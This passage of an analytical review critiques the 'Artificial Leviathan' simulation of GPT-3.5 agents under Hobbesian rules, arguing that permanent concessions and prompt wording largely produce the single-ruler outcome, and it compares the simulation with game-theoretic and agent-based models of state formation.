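The violence rate counts only robberies that the target resists, so it can fall because there are fewer robberies or because targets resist less often. Before convergence, targets resisted 80% of robberies (0.312 out of 0.391), compared with 27% under one ruler. If they had kept resisting 80%, the violence rate would still have fallen to about 0.030, so fewer robberies account for roughly 94% of the drop. The rest comes from less resistance, which the rules partly impose. A ruler that took all of its subordinates' food every day would add nothing to the violence rate.

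### Where the extra farming and trade came from

Dai and colleagues attribute the growth of farming and trade to security. They argue that agents under a common power turn from robbery and resistance to growing their own food and trading. Their conclusion describes a commonwealth of peace and "flourishing mutual trade".

But an agent has only one action a day, and the shares of robbery, farming and trade must add up to 1. If agents rob less, they must farm or trade more. So the increases in farming and trade are new information only if they differ from what the fall in robbery would produce by itself.

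Before convergence, farming and trade together made up 0.477 + 0.132 = 0.609 of actions. Farming was 78.3% of this and trade 21.7%. Under one ruler, robbery took up 0.037 of actions and left 0.963 for the other two. If agents had divided this in the same proportions as before, the result would have been

farming: 0.963 × 0.783 ≈ 0.754

trade: 0.963 × 0.217 ≈ 0.209.

The observed values were 0.737 and 0.228. Trade grew slightly more than the calculation predicts and farming slightly less, each by just under 0.02. The drop in robbery alone can therefore explain about four-fifths of the rise in trade. The remaining fifth could be a real shift towards trade, but a difference this small could also come from the mixture of settings in the 85 runs.

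The agents did not become more willing to accept an offer either. They accepted 33% of trade offers before convergence (0.044 out of 0.132) and 30% after (0.068 out of 0.228). If a ruler had made them trust one another more, one would expect this rate to rise. Subordinates read that their superior will punish anyone who cheats in a trade, which is close to Hobbes's reason for thinking that covenants become safe under a sovereign.

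Even the 30% may overstate their willingness. Under the prompts for both sides, a subordinate accepts any trade its superior proposes. If the ruler makes one offer in nine and its subordinate always accepts, a 30% overall rate means that agents accept only about 1.7 of the other eight offers, or 21%. The comparison isn't exact, because many agents already had a superior before convergence and some of those earlier acceptances were also obligatory. But these numbers show no sign of growing trust.

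The agents traded little even after the increase, so "flourishing" overstates it. A rate of 0.068 amounts to 0.6 completed trades a day among nine agents, up from 0.4. At that rate, an average agent would make a successful offer about once every two weeks.

The action rates also show that the agents had little need to rob. A farming turn yields about 5 units of food on average for an agent with its original 10 units of land. At the farming rate before convergence, the group produced about 0.477 × 5 ≈ 2.4 units per agent a day, while each agent ate 1. The group therefore had more than twice the food it needed while robbing was at its worst, though individual agents may have lost their land and gone hungry.

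This casts doubt on a common description of the experiment. Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, cite it as showing that survival incentives and pressure on resources can lead to more cooperative social structures. The pressure came mostly from the prompt, in which hungry agents read that they must rob to survive. The resulting structure was cooperative mainly in that agents left one another alone. They farmed on three-quarters of their turns and rejected most proposed trades.

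### What the agents still decide

The rules don't require any agent to rob or concede. Nine agents that farmed every day would be well fed and stay independent forever. Agents that robbed but never gave in would also stay independent. In both cases the daily chance of a merger is zero, so the argument for convergence doesn't apply. For the agents to merge, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to choose robbery and, at least occasionally, surrender.

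The agents seem to have conceded fairly readily. At the pooled rates, nine agents would fight about 0.312 × 9 × 21 ≈ 59 times in 21 days. Each fight has one loser, and eight agents have to concede before one is left. Even if future subordinates had lost every fight to their future superiors, each would have lost only about seven times on average before conceding. The real number was probably much lower, because many of the fights must have been between other pairs or had the opposite result. The prompt told agents to concede only after losing "many times" to the same robber, but convergence took weeks instead of months because the model evidently interpreted "many" as a fairly small number.

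How the pace of mergers changes during a run is also open. If the daily chance of a merger is constant, each of the eight mergers takes an eighth of the total time on average. If instead every pair of independent agents were equally likely to merge, mergers would slow down as the number of pairs fell from 36 among nine agents to one between the last two. The final merger would then take 9/16 of the total time on average, or about 12 days out of 21. Mergers could also speed up, because an agent concedes after repeated defeats by the same robber, and these accumulate fastest when it has only one rival left. A chart of the number of independent agents by day would help distinguish these patterns, and it would show more about how the agents decide than the date of convergence does.

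Finally, the rules don't determine which agent becomes the ruler. If agents choose at random, each has a 1 in 9 chance. Strength should improve an agent's chances only a little, because most fights are close to even. If the strongest agent ruled in far more than one run in nine, that would be evidence that concessions tracked the outcomes of fights and did not come only from the model's occasional tendency to output the word "concede".

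### The case for robustness

Dai and colleagues defend the result mainly by pointing to its stability. They argue that getting the same outcome in four identical runs shows that the transition is reliable. They also changed the averages and spreads of the agents' traits and found little effect on behaviour. Of the correlations between these parameters and the outcome measures, 62.5% were smaller than 0.1 before convergence and 67.5% were after it. They suggest that a common power may have stabilised the agents' behaviour, so that individual traits matter less once it exists.

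Those two percentages differ very little. If there were 40 correlations, the smallest number that produces both figures, 25 were below 0.1 before convergence and 27 after. Two more weak correlations are little evidence of a stabilising effect. The low correlations after convergence could also have a simpler cause, which is that agents farm on most days and rarely rob, leaving little variation to explain.

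The stability of the outcome also has two possible explanations. Self-interested agents may tend to end up under a single ruler whatever their temperaments. Or permanent concessions may lead to one ruler under almost any behaviour, even if the agents decided by coin toss. Repeating the run or changing the agents' traits can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same result.

Dai and colleagues also see the opacity of the model's choices as partly an advantage, because it makes the simulated society varied and "less scripted". In their view, power becomes concentrated and conflict declines through many separate, self-interested decisions by agents with no shared picture of the whole. This is a fair description of the individual decisions. But however unpredictable those decisions are, the number of independent agents can fall but never rise, so the rules can still determine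 the outcome.

Surveys of the field have tended to treat the simulation's end state as the finding. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) discusses *Artificial Leviathan* under the heading "Emergence of social structure" and concludes from this family of simulations that social intelligence can arise "not by design, but as a consequence of interaction". But the emergence of a single ruler in *Artificial Leviathan* was due in large part to the experiment's design. The claim is easier to defend for the drop in robbery, provided that the text given to subordinates didn't cause the drop.

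*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that observing a collective pattern does not show which candidate rule produced it. The paper recommends changing the suspected cause, measuring the effect, and checking whether that effect holds across different models and wordings. Here, that would mean running the same society with concessions that a subordinate can revoke. If one ruler still emerged and lasted, the permanence of concessions would not be the explanation, and the Hobbesian interpretation would gain a lot of support. If alliances formed and dissolved instead, the single ruler in the original runs would be mostly a product of the rule that made concessions permanent.

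*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026), an audit of social simulations with language models, applies a similar test to individual instructions in a prompt. An instruction steers the outcome if the simulation could run without it but the reported phenomenon would plausibly disappear. The audit covers 576 studies and found this kind of steering in 50.6% of the judgments it collected. Six language models made those judgments from the text of the prompts. They agreed only moderately with human readers and tended to flag ordinary personality traits as steering when the human readers did not.

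Deleting an instruction and rerunning the experiment gives better evidence than such judgments. In one experiment that the audit reproduced, on the spread of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the habit of believing what fits one's existing views. After the auditors removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%, so the instruction had produced a large part of the effect but not all of it.

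Several lines in the Leviathan prompts could get the same treatment. The simulation would still run if agents did not read that hungry agents must rob, that glory matters more than survival, or that no ethical considerations restrain them. Without these lines, agents might rob much less, and without robbery there would be no concessions and no ruler.

Whether the agents' built-in greed and suspicion count against the experiment depends on what it is meant to show. *The PIMMUR Principles* allows researchers to make most agents highly selfish to study how selfish individuals behave, but not to study behaviour in general. By that standard, Dai and colleagues can give their agents these traits to study where greedy, suspicious agents end up. The choice is harder to justify when they suggest that the agents behave in ways reminiscent of humans, because they then needed to test whether the agents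 would be greedy and suspicious without being made so.

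## Models of submission without language models

When concessions are permanent, even agents that choose at random end up under one ruler. For decades before language-model agents existed, theorists studied how government emerges from disorder, mostly without assuming that concessions are permanent. Some used payoff tables and others used short computer programs. Their results are the baseline for the Hobbes experiment, because a language model adds something only where its agents behave differently from simpler ones.

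### Choosing a ruler as a coordination game

Hobbes says that the majority's choice of sovereign binds everyone, but he doesn't explain how a majority forms when each person would like to rule. The philosopher Jean Hampton took up this problem in her 1986 book *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition*. In *Critical Notice*, a review of the book, Zenzinger presents Hampton's argument as a series of small games.

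In Hampton's account, the fighting comes from shortsightedness. Some people consider only the encounter in front of them. The rest are prudent, but they refuse to cooperate out of self-defence because they cannot tell which kind of person they are dealing with. Choosing a ruler is a different game, in which everyone would most like to rule but would rather live under somebody else than have no ruler. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend their time together but disagree about what to do. In the Pomona College seminar handout *Prisoner's dilemma and coordination games*, the candidates are Charles and Oliver, presumably named after Charles I and Oliver Cromwell.

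Suppose each side gets 3 if its own candidate rules, 2 if the other side's candidate rules, and 0 if the sides disagree and the war goes on. The first number in each cell is the payoff to Charles's side.

| | Oliver's side backs Charles | Oliver's side backs Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Charles's side backs Charles** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Charles's side backs Oliver** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both sides back the same candidate, neither gains by switching alone, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. There is one such equilibrium for each candidate, and the payoffs favour neither.

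There is also an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. Suppose Charles's side backs Charles with probability p. Oliver's side can then expect 2p from backing Charles and 3(1 − p) from backing Oliver. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 0.6. By the same reasoning, Oliver's side backs Oliver with probability 0.6. The probability that they agree on Charles is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the probability that they agree on Oliver is the same, so they disagree 52% of the time. Each side can expect only 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get if both sides agreed on the other side's ruler.

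Disagreement need not last. If the two sides could try again with the same odds, they would fail five times in a row only about 4% of the time. The usual outcome is therefore one ruler, provided that both sides prefer subjection to war. If a side gets a from its own candidate and b from the other's, the chance of disagreement is

(a² + b²) / (a + b)².

With a = 10 and b = 1, it rises to 83%. If b is negative, subjection is worse than war, so each side does best to hold out whatever the other does, and the war never ends.

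The Leviathan prompt doesn't make clear which side of this line its agents are on. It ranks glory above self-preservation, and an agent that took this literally might well prefer war to subjection. But the agent's desire for peace is a reason to concede.

Hampton suggests several ways to break the tie. One person can promise the other something in return for giving way, the two can negotiate, or a larger group can vote repeatedly. In Mikelman's detailed account of the voting, *Electing the Leviathan* (2014), everyone votes for himself on the first ballot. Some people then switch to a candidate they could accept as ruler and who has a chance of winning, until somebody has a majority. Mikelman thinks voters would consider a candidate's chances before his merits, because they would rather have a ruler they dislike than none. The political theorist Russell Hardin went further and argued that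 it hardly matters whom they choose. Mikelman disagrees, partly because an election would then have no advantage over a lottery.

Zenzinger objects that negotiation and tactical voting require foresight, which shortsighted people lack. The prudent would have to pick the ruler among themselves and then force everyone else to submit, so the commonwealth would arise partly by institution and partly by acquisition. Hampton's account also needs enough shortsighted people to cause a war and enough prudent people to end it.

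The new ruler then needs people to enforce his orders, and each subject would rather leave this to others. Hampton compares the situation to three farmers who can drain a shared meadow if any two of them do the work. Each would most like the other two to do it, but a farmer who sees that only one other has volunteered may prefer to help. Sollars (2003), in *Hampton on Free Riding*, notes that her argument covers goods that people produce in a single step, such as a drained meadow. The comparison is less convincing for policing, which comes in degrees, because one missing constable rarely makes the difference between order and war.

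Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, thinks commentators have paid too much attention to the problem of how people leave the state of nature. Hobbes wanted to show that no rational person would choose to live without a state. If nobody could get out of the state of nature, that would be one more reason not to fall into it. Eggers adds that Hobbes conceded that most states began with conquest. This is a good defence of Hobbes, but it does not help an experiment whose main result is how agents leave the state of nature.

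### Tribute and the growth of blocs

Under conquest, nobody has to choose a ruler, because whoever wins rules. *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors* (Axelrod, 1995) simulates a form of conquest based on extortion. Ten actors, representing states, sit in a circle. Each starts with between 300 and 500 units of wealth and gains 20 more every year. Three times a year, the program picks an actor at random and lets it demand tribute from a neighbour.

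The neighbour can either fight or pay 250 units (or all it has, if that is less). In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other side's wealth. If an actor with 400 units fights one with 300, the richer loses 75 and the poorer loses 100, leaving them with 325 and 200.

Actors follow fixed rules when they choose whom to demand payment from and whether to pay or fight. The demander multiplies each target's vulnerability by the amount that target could pay, and picks the target with the highest product. Vulnerability is the demander's wealth minus the target's, divided by the demander's wealth. If no target is poorer than the demander, it makes no demand. A target fights only if fighting would cost it less than paying.

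A target without allies therefore pays only if the demander has at least 1,000 units or at least four times the target's wealth. Nobody is that rich at the start, so early demands lead to fights. An actor with 500 units that threatens a neighbour with 400 gains nothing and loses 100. Axelrod found that an actor did much better if it made no demand when the target would lose less by fighting than by paying. If all ten actors followed this policy from the start, nobody would demand anything for about 26 years, until the richest had saved 1,000 units and could begin to extort the others.

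Actors gain followers through what Axelrod calls commitment, which starts at zero between any two actors. It rises by 10 percentage points when one pays the other tribute or when they fight on the same side, and falls by 10 points when they fight on opposite sides. In a war, other actors join the side to which they are more committed and contribute a percentage of their wealth equal to their commitment to that side. An actor can target actors beyond its neighbours only if everyone in between joins it.

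In the first run, actor 5 made its first demand in year 9. It demanded payment from actor 4, which fought and fared worse. A year later, actor 4 was too weak to fight again and paid. Paying made it 10% committed to actor 5, which could then reach actor 3 with its support. Actor 3 also paid. When actor 2 refused to pay in year 14, actors 3, 4 and 5 fought it together.

Axelrod ran the model five times with the same settings and got very different histories. In one run there were no fights after year 200. In another, the strongest actor was drawn into the wars of weak allies late in the run. It contributed 10% of its wealth to the first war and 20% to the next, because each war raised its commitment to its allies. The fighting eventually destroyed more than three-quarters of all wealth. Even runs of 10,000 years did not stabilize. The usual outcome is several powerful actors in a few blocs,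 often two, with recurring wars.

Members of Axelrod's blocs obeyed without any rule requiring it. None ever fought the strongest actor in its own bloc, though several could have attacked it together. In the Leviathan experiment, the program takes away a subordinate's right to resist, so we can't infer anything from its obedience to its superior.

The number of dominant actors depends on how far actors can reach. When Axelrod let every actor reach every other, as navies let states do, a single powerful actor tended to dominate. Independent agents in Leviathan can likewise rob any other independent agent, so his result gives some reason to expect a dominant agent there even if subordinates could withdraw their concessions. The comparison is rough because Axelrod's leaders, unlike Leviathan's, gain strength from their followers.

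### Bandits who settle down

In Axelrod's model, the yearly harvest stays at 20 however much tribute an actor has to pay. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) considers victims who produce less when they expect to lose what they make, and he distinguishes two kinds of robber. A roving bandit takes what he finds and moves on, so people who expect him have little reason to grow anything he could steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory, keeps other thieves out and robs the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them enough to keep working.

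Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who used his army to suppress bandits. Warlords of the time taxed heavily and kept much of the money for themselves, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

An invented village shows why. It produces 100 sacks of grain without taxes and one sack less for every percentage point of tax.

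| Tax rate | Harvest | Ruler's share | Left for the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who wants as much grain as possible taxes at 50%. The village would like a much lower tax, but it still keeps 25 sacks, while bandits who took everything would soon leave it with nothing to harvest.

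The ruler's share also determines what he is willing to build. At 50%, he gets half of any increase in the harvest, so he pays for a ditch that costs 10 sacks only if it adds at least 20. The village as a whole would gain from a ditch that added 15, but he would get back only 7.5.

All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay. If he expects to rule for less than ten years, he gains more by seizing an ox worth 10 sacks than by collecting the 1 sack of tax it brings in each year. Olson argues that this temptation, together with uncertain succession, is why economies rarely do well under dictatorship for more than a generation.

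In Olson's account, each territory that somebody can hold usually ends up with one ruler, so a country may have several, as in Feng's China. His argument requires that theft reduces production and that the ruler cares about his future income. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether rulers such as Stalin and Mao behaved like profit-maximisers.

In the Leviathan experiment, theft does not reduce total production, because one agent can farm any amount of land in a single action. Nine farmers with 10 units of land each together harvest an average of 45 units of food a day. A ruler that had taken all 90 units of land would harvest the same amount alone. It would lose nothing by ruining its subordinates, so Olson's theory cannot explain why rulers robbed on at most about a quarter of their turns.

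Olson's theory also suggests that nine agents should not need a ruler. Someone who works to keep the peace among a million people gets only about a millionth of the benefit of his work. In a group of nine, he gets a ninth, and the others notice if he stops. Olson points to hunter-gatherer bands of 50 to 100 people, including children, which normally keep order by agreement and often have no chief. He thinks large societies get their governments from bandits because voluntary agreement fails at that size. The Leviathan agents could not try a general agreement because they could communicate only through trade offers.

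In *Modelling the Social Contract*, a 2023 simulation without a ruler, self-interested agents draw on a resource that anyone can use. Some acquire a norm of altruism, and those who do can enter into a contract. A stable contract emerges only under some settings, depending on how many altruists there are and how profitable cooperation is.

### Learning agents and an elected sovereign

Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, tried a commonwealth by institution on agents that learn from rewards. The work is a Harvard undergraduate thesis, and its agents use Q-learning, a method that involves no language. An agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After it acts, it updates the estimate:

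new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value available next).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get. Suppose the old value is 5, the reward is 2 and the best value available next is 4. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the new value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.5 × 4) = 4.9. An agent with γ = 0 learns to maximize only its immediate reward, much like Hampton's shortsighted people.

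Long thought these agents were good stand-ins for the people in *Leviathan* because they are deterministic machines that pursue their own interest. He reasoned that if they fit Hobbes's account of human nature, Hobbes's political remedy should work on them too. Their self-interest is part of the algorithm, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo was given a prompt that described it as self-centred.

Ordinary Q-learners often fail to cooperate because each treats the others as part of its surroundings, even though they are learning too. Long describes the problem as a stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 points each if they hunt a deer together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the deer and 1 if the other also goes after a hare. A hunter who hunts the deer alone gets nothing. A hunter should therefore hunt the deer only if he thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

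Long made the agents account for their opponents' learning, let them decide by majority vote, and had the vote lead to a sovereign that changes the rewards they learn from. In the stag hunt, for example, a sovereign could fine hunters 2 points for hunting a hare. If a hunter's partner hunts the stag, the hunter would then get 4 points for hunting the stag and 1 for hunting a hare. If the partner hunts a hare, the hunter would get 0 for hunting the stag and −1 for hunting a hare. Hunting the stag would be the better choice in either case.

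Long designed the Civilization Game to model the state of nature. He compared the modified agents with ordinary Q-learners in the game and reported that the modified agents cooperated. They end up with one elected sovereign, an outcome that depends on giving that sovereign control over rewards. Agents cannot refuse a penalty that arrives as part of their reward, so Hampton's problem of finding people to enforce the ruler's orders does not arise. The thesis is therefore better evidence that punishment can make learning agents cooperate than that these agents could create the power to punish on their own.

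### Where language could make a difference

Axelrod fixed the tribute at 250 units so that his actors would not have to calculate what to demand. Agents that can talk could negotiate the amount. A weak agent might offer a tenth of its harvest for protection from one neighbour, or agree to obey only as long as the protection lasts. Two rivals might also settle Hampton's game with the kind of promise she suggests, in which one gives way now and the other next time. Negotiation could produce limited rulers or defensive alliances, which the Leviathan program excludes because every concession has the same terms.

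Language could also spread reputations. Axelrod's actors all know one another's wealth and commitments, and a demander always carries out its threat if the target refuses. He justifies this rule by assuming that the demander needs to protect its reputation, but the actors do not have to earn one. Agents that talk could warn others about a robber who keeps attacking after being paid, or recommend a ruler who had protected them. Hobbes's answer to the fool relies on people learning how others have behaved, since a known cheat has trouble finding allies. In *Artificial Leviathan*, an agent's log contains only events in which it took part, so it has no record of a robber's attacks on other agents.

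Finally, language-model agents can give reasons, which would help with questions that the older models settle by assumption. Mikelman has to work out from Hobbes's text whether voters would care more about a candidate's merits or his chances of winning. An experimenter could ask the agents which matters more to them and compare their answers with their votes. If the Leviathan program asked robbed agents to add a sentence of explanation to their one-word answer, an observer could check whether agents that mention repeated defeats had lost repeatedly.

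## How memory, randomness and prompt wording change the path

In their other experiments, Dai and colleagues kept concessions permanent and varied how much the agents remembered, how random the model's answers were, the agents' traits and the size of the group, usually with three runs per setting. Shorter memories and less random answers delayed or prevented the emergence of a single ruler. The other changes made little difference, though some were too weak to be much of a test.

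### Memory and the count of defeats

Dai and colleagues cut the agents' log from 30 events to 20 and to 10, and in the extreme case to the previous day's events. With reduced memory, convergence took more than 90 days on average, compared with 21 in the plotted baseline run. They also write that agents with one day of memory never reached a commonwealth, and that all three of their benchmarks held whenever they varied memory depth. These statements can't all be true of the same runs. Perhaps some of the one-day runs converged very late and others never did.

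A delay was predictable from the prompt, which describes conceding as right only after an agent has lost many times to the same robber. The agent's log is its only record of those losses, so a shorter log makes the condition harder to meet.

The pooled action rates give a rough idea of how much harder. Before convergence, an agent takes one action a day and on average receives 0.39 robbery attempts and 0.13 trade offers, so its log grows by about 1.5 events a day. It resists about 0.31 robberies a day. If its eight rivals rob it equally often and win half of the fights, it loses to any particular one of them about once every 51 days. The chance that a log covering d days contains at least three losses to that rival is then

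1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2), with λ = d/51.

| Memory depth | Days the log covers | Chance of three recorded losses to a given robber |
|---|---|---|
| 30 events | about 20 | 0.7% |
| 20 events | about 13 | 0.2% |
| 10 events | about 7 | 0.03% |
| One day | 1 | none |

Real robbers probably return to the same victims, which would raise the first three chances but leave the pattern similar. Cutting the log to a third of its length makes three recorded losses more than twenty times less likely.

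With a one-day memory, an agent cannot meet the prompt's condition for conceding, which is that it has lost to the robber "many times". A robber has one action a day, so the victim's log can show only one robbery by it. An agent that followed the instruction literally would never concede, so if some one-day runs did converge, GPT-3.5 Turbo must have conceded without the required record. Dai and colleagues suggest that agents with a one-day memory keep fighting until their resources run out and then have to submit for protection. This is possible because every prompt lists the agent's current land and food, regardless of what is in its log.

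The table also suggests that a longer memory would not have made the baseline converge much sooner. A memory of thirty events covers about 20 days, and the plotted run converged on day 21, so its agents had forgotten almost nothing by then.

Across 83 runs, the correlation between memory depth and convergence time was −0.38, so memory depth accounts for about 14% of the variance in convergence time (0.38² ≈ 0.14). This probably understates memory's importance. At three runs per setting, only about nine runs had a shortened memory, and the rest differed from one another for other reasons, such as top-p. Correlation also measures how well a straight line fits, but the prompt makes the effect of memory closer to a threshold.

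Memory matters in *Artificial Leviathan* because the prompt makes surrender depend on it. Dai and colleagues recognise that the effect of memory is consistent with their prompt, which asks agents not to yield readily, but they also take it as a sign that agents with memory adapt. That is true in a limited sense, since the agents evidently use their logs. But a short program that conceded after three defeats would also take longer to concede if someone shortened its list of defeats. Agents that toss a coin when robbed come under one ruler in about 15 days without any memory.

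In older simulations, a formula usually fixes how agents use their memory. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) argues that language-model agents are different because the model interprets its history, and the effect of memory can emerge from that interpretation. The paper tests this by giving Gemini-based agents histories of different lengths. The Leviathan agents fall between these two cases because the prompt specifies that they should look for defeats, but the model decides how many defeats are "many".

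Dai and colleagues found another sign of adaptation in the timing of robberies. Robbers waited longer before their next attempt if the target had resisted than if it had not, a statistically significant difference. The prompt instructs agents to rob more if robbery has worked for them, so this is good evidence that the model connects that instruction with its log, but weaker evidence that it would learn from experience without the instruction. The comparison also pools all phases of the experiments, so some of the unresisted robberies were committed by superiors against subordinates who had no right to refuse.

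### What remains after a memory wipe

In another setting, Dai and colleagues deleted an agent's whole log whenever its role changed, which they describe as switching between subordinate and superior. This presumably includes a lone agent's first concession or first follower. Convergence took 36 days instead of 21.

A likely reason is that a victory erased the winner's log of its own defeats. Suppose agent 1 has lost to agent 6 twice and then gains agent 3 as its first subordinate. Agent 1's log is now empty, and agent 6 has to start again. The 15-day difference is not conclusive. If mergers happen at a constant daily rate, the convergence time of a single run has a standard deviation of about 6 days when the average is 21, and 11 days when it is 36. With four baseline runs and three altered ones, a difference of 15 days is about two standard errors.

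The memory wipe also widened the difference between behaviour before and after concession. Accepted trades, for example, increased 1.54 times as much as in the baseline. Subordinates might rob so little because they learned from the fighting that robbery does them more harm than good, or because they follow the more reassuring text in their new prompt. A wiped agent has no record of the fighting, yet its behaviour changed more than in the baseline, so subordinates don't need to have learned anything from the state of nature to become peaceful.

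The remaining explanations are the new text and the new limits on whom a subordinate may rob, and the wipe can't separate them. But it does suggest that the old log was hindering peace. An agent whose 30 remembered events are full of robberies has reason to doubt the reassuring description of the people around it as familiar, while an agent with an empty log has only that description to go on.

### Predictable agents that never give in

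Each agent kept its own top-p, the sampling parameter that stands for reason, throughout a run. The program drew these values from a distribution centred on 0.5 in one condition and about 0.91 in another. Lower values delayed or prevented convergence. At about 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted.

A cutoff of 0.5 could do this almost mechanically, by making the most common behaviour the only one without changing how well the model reasons. In the plotted baseline run, more than 60% of early actions were robberies. If the model gives "rob" a probability of 0.6 on a typical turn, the cutoff removes every other option and the agent robs every time. Likewise, a target that would have resisted 80% of robberies, the pooled rate before convergence, resists all of them.

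The total absence of concessions is more revealing. If all nine agents rob every day and every target resists, there are nine fights a day, and each agent is in two of them on average. Its 30-event log then consists entirely of fights, about 15 of them defeats. Even so, "concede" apparently never became the model's most probable answer, or the agents would have started to concede every time. In the baseline runs, where top-p was 1, agents therefore probably conceded mostly when the random draw picked the less probable answer, and eight such draws are enough to produce a single ruler.

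In the 2024 version, Dai and colleagues concluded that farming and trade become much less appealing to "rational actors" in this world, but the food supply makes that hard to accept. The nine agents start with 18 units of food between them and eat nine a day. If nobody farms, the food runs out after two days. Every agent is then hungry with nothing left to steal, so an agent that wanted to eat would farm.

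Robbery could still be rational for an agent that cared only about rank, since won battles count towards social position and the prompt places glory above survival. But a low top-p makes an agent stick to the model's first choice every day, which is rational only if that choice is good. An experimenter could test whether a lower top-p improves decisions by giving the agents choices with a known best answer, such as whether to rob a neighbour who has no food, and counting how often they choose correctly at each setting.

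Dai and colleagues suggest that more predictable agents refuse to concede because conceding would mean a lifetime of surveillance and possible punishment. But an agent that has never conceded has not read most of those terms, so the terms can hardly explain its refusal. The researchers also suggest that such agents might still converge in longer runs, which could happen if "concede" eventually became the more probable answer.

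At the other extreme, some agents chose actions that do not exist, such as "party" and "inherit". One agent explained that inheriting the land and food of its previous self was the most convenient option. The revised paper attributes these answers to top-p values near 1.0. But 1 is the baseline value, so the baseline agents should have been inventing actions too. A higher temperature is a better explanation, because it makes improbable words more likely. The 2024 version also describes runs in which the researchers raised the temperature, in one setting to about 1.4 on average.

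### Traits and group size

Most correlations between the agents' traits and their behaviour were weak. The society also still met the three benchmarks when Dai and colleagues drew the traits from a uniform distribution, in which every value in a range is equally likely. They infer that language models may respond little to individual words or phrases.

Covetousness is a poor basis for that inference. Agents read that it ranges from 1.1 to 1.6, but the program draws it from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 5. Only about 4% of values drawn this way lie between 1.1 and 1.6, and about 40% are negative. In a group of nine, there is a 69% chance that no agent's value falls within the range. An agent might read that its covetousness is −3.8 on a scale that starts at 1.1, and it is unclear what a model should do with that. If the program instead moves out-of-range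 values to the nearest end of the scale, nearly all agents are at one end or the other, and a small change in the average has little effect.

Aggressiveness has a milder form of the same problem. Its values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about a third fall outside the stated range of −1 to 1. A weak correlation between such values and behaviour could mean that the society is robust to differences in character, or equally that the model never got usable information about character.

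The number of runs is also small. If Dai and colleagues tested a trait at five values with three runs each, they had 15 runs. With 15 independent runs, a correlation of 0.1 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.6, which includes substantial effects.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) uses a more informative method, removing parts of the prompt. Its agents repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, and the standard prompt gives each agent a number for its tendency to cooperate. One variant removes only this number, and another removes most of the description of the agent's inner state. The models responded differently to these changes, with no consistent pattern across model families. In *Artificial Leviathan*, deleting the trait numbers would show whether they affect behavior at all, and the result would be easier to interpret than the effect of raising or lowering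 an average.

Group size did not correlate strongly with how often agents farmed, traded or robbed in groups of five, nine or fifteen. It is more likely to affect the time to convergence. In a larger group, each agent divides its robberies among more targets, so it takes longer for one agent to lose many times to the same rival. Size matters little for agents that choose at random and toss a coin when robbed. By the earlier calculation, they would need about 10 days to converge in a group of five, 15 in a group of nine and 19 in a group of fifteen.

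Part of the stability may also come from how the researchers chose the defaults. They set the trait distributions "empirically" and kept differences in strength small so that no single agent would dominate too early. They say the resulting ranges give plausible diversity "while maintaining convergence toward emergent social order". If they chose these values partly because the society converged, its convergence in the baseline runs is less surprising, and settings they did not tune provide more useful evidence.

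### One persona in three formats

Dai and colleagues also tried different prompt designs. They plot the results but do not explain what they changed. Simpler simulations, in which researchers changed only one part of a prompt, give better evidence on how wording matters.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as ordinary prose, a bulleted list and a small table, and ran each version 30 times.

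OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its decisions with the prose version, but in only 23.0% with the list. The version used would therefore determine whether an observer concluded that self-interested agents learn to cooperate.

The wording of the three texts differs slightly. The list turns "staying competitive" from the end of a sentence into a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive". But the table has the same instruction, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about as often with the table as with the prose, so that instruction alone can't explain the drop.

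Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models. They also described the game in different ways, for example in moral terms. They presented the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The figures below are the largest differences in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| Model | Persona format | Description of the game | Format of the history |
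|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Neither of Gemini's last two figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. The format of the history mattered much less than the format of the persona, so it probably makes little difference that the Leviathan log is written as sentences rather than a table. This result doesn't apply to the log's length, which affects what an agent knows as well as how it reads the log.

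Differences between models matter as much as differences between formats. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have thought persona format nearly harmless. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which simulates cooperation in networks, similarly treats the choice of model as a substantive assumption rather than a technical detail. Every Leviathan run used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

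### How interaction enlarges or shrinks a difference

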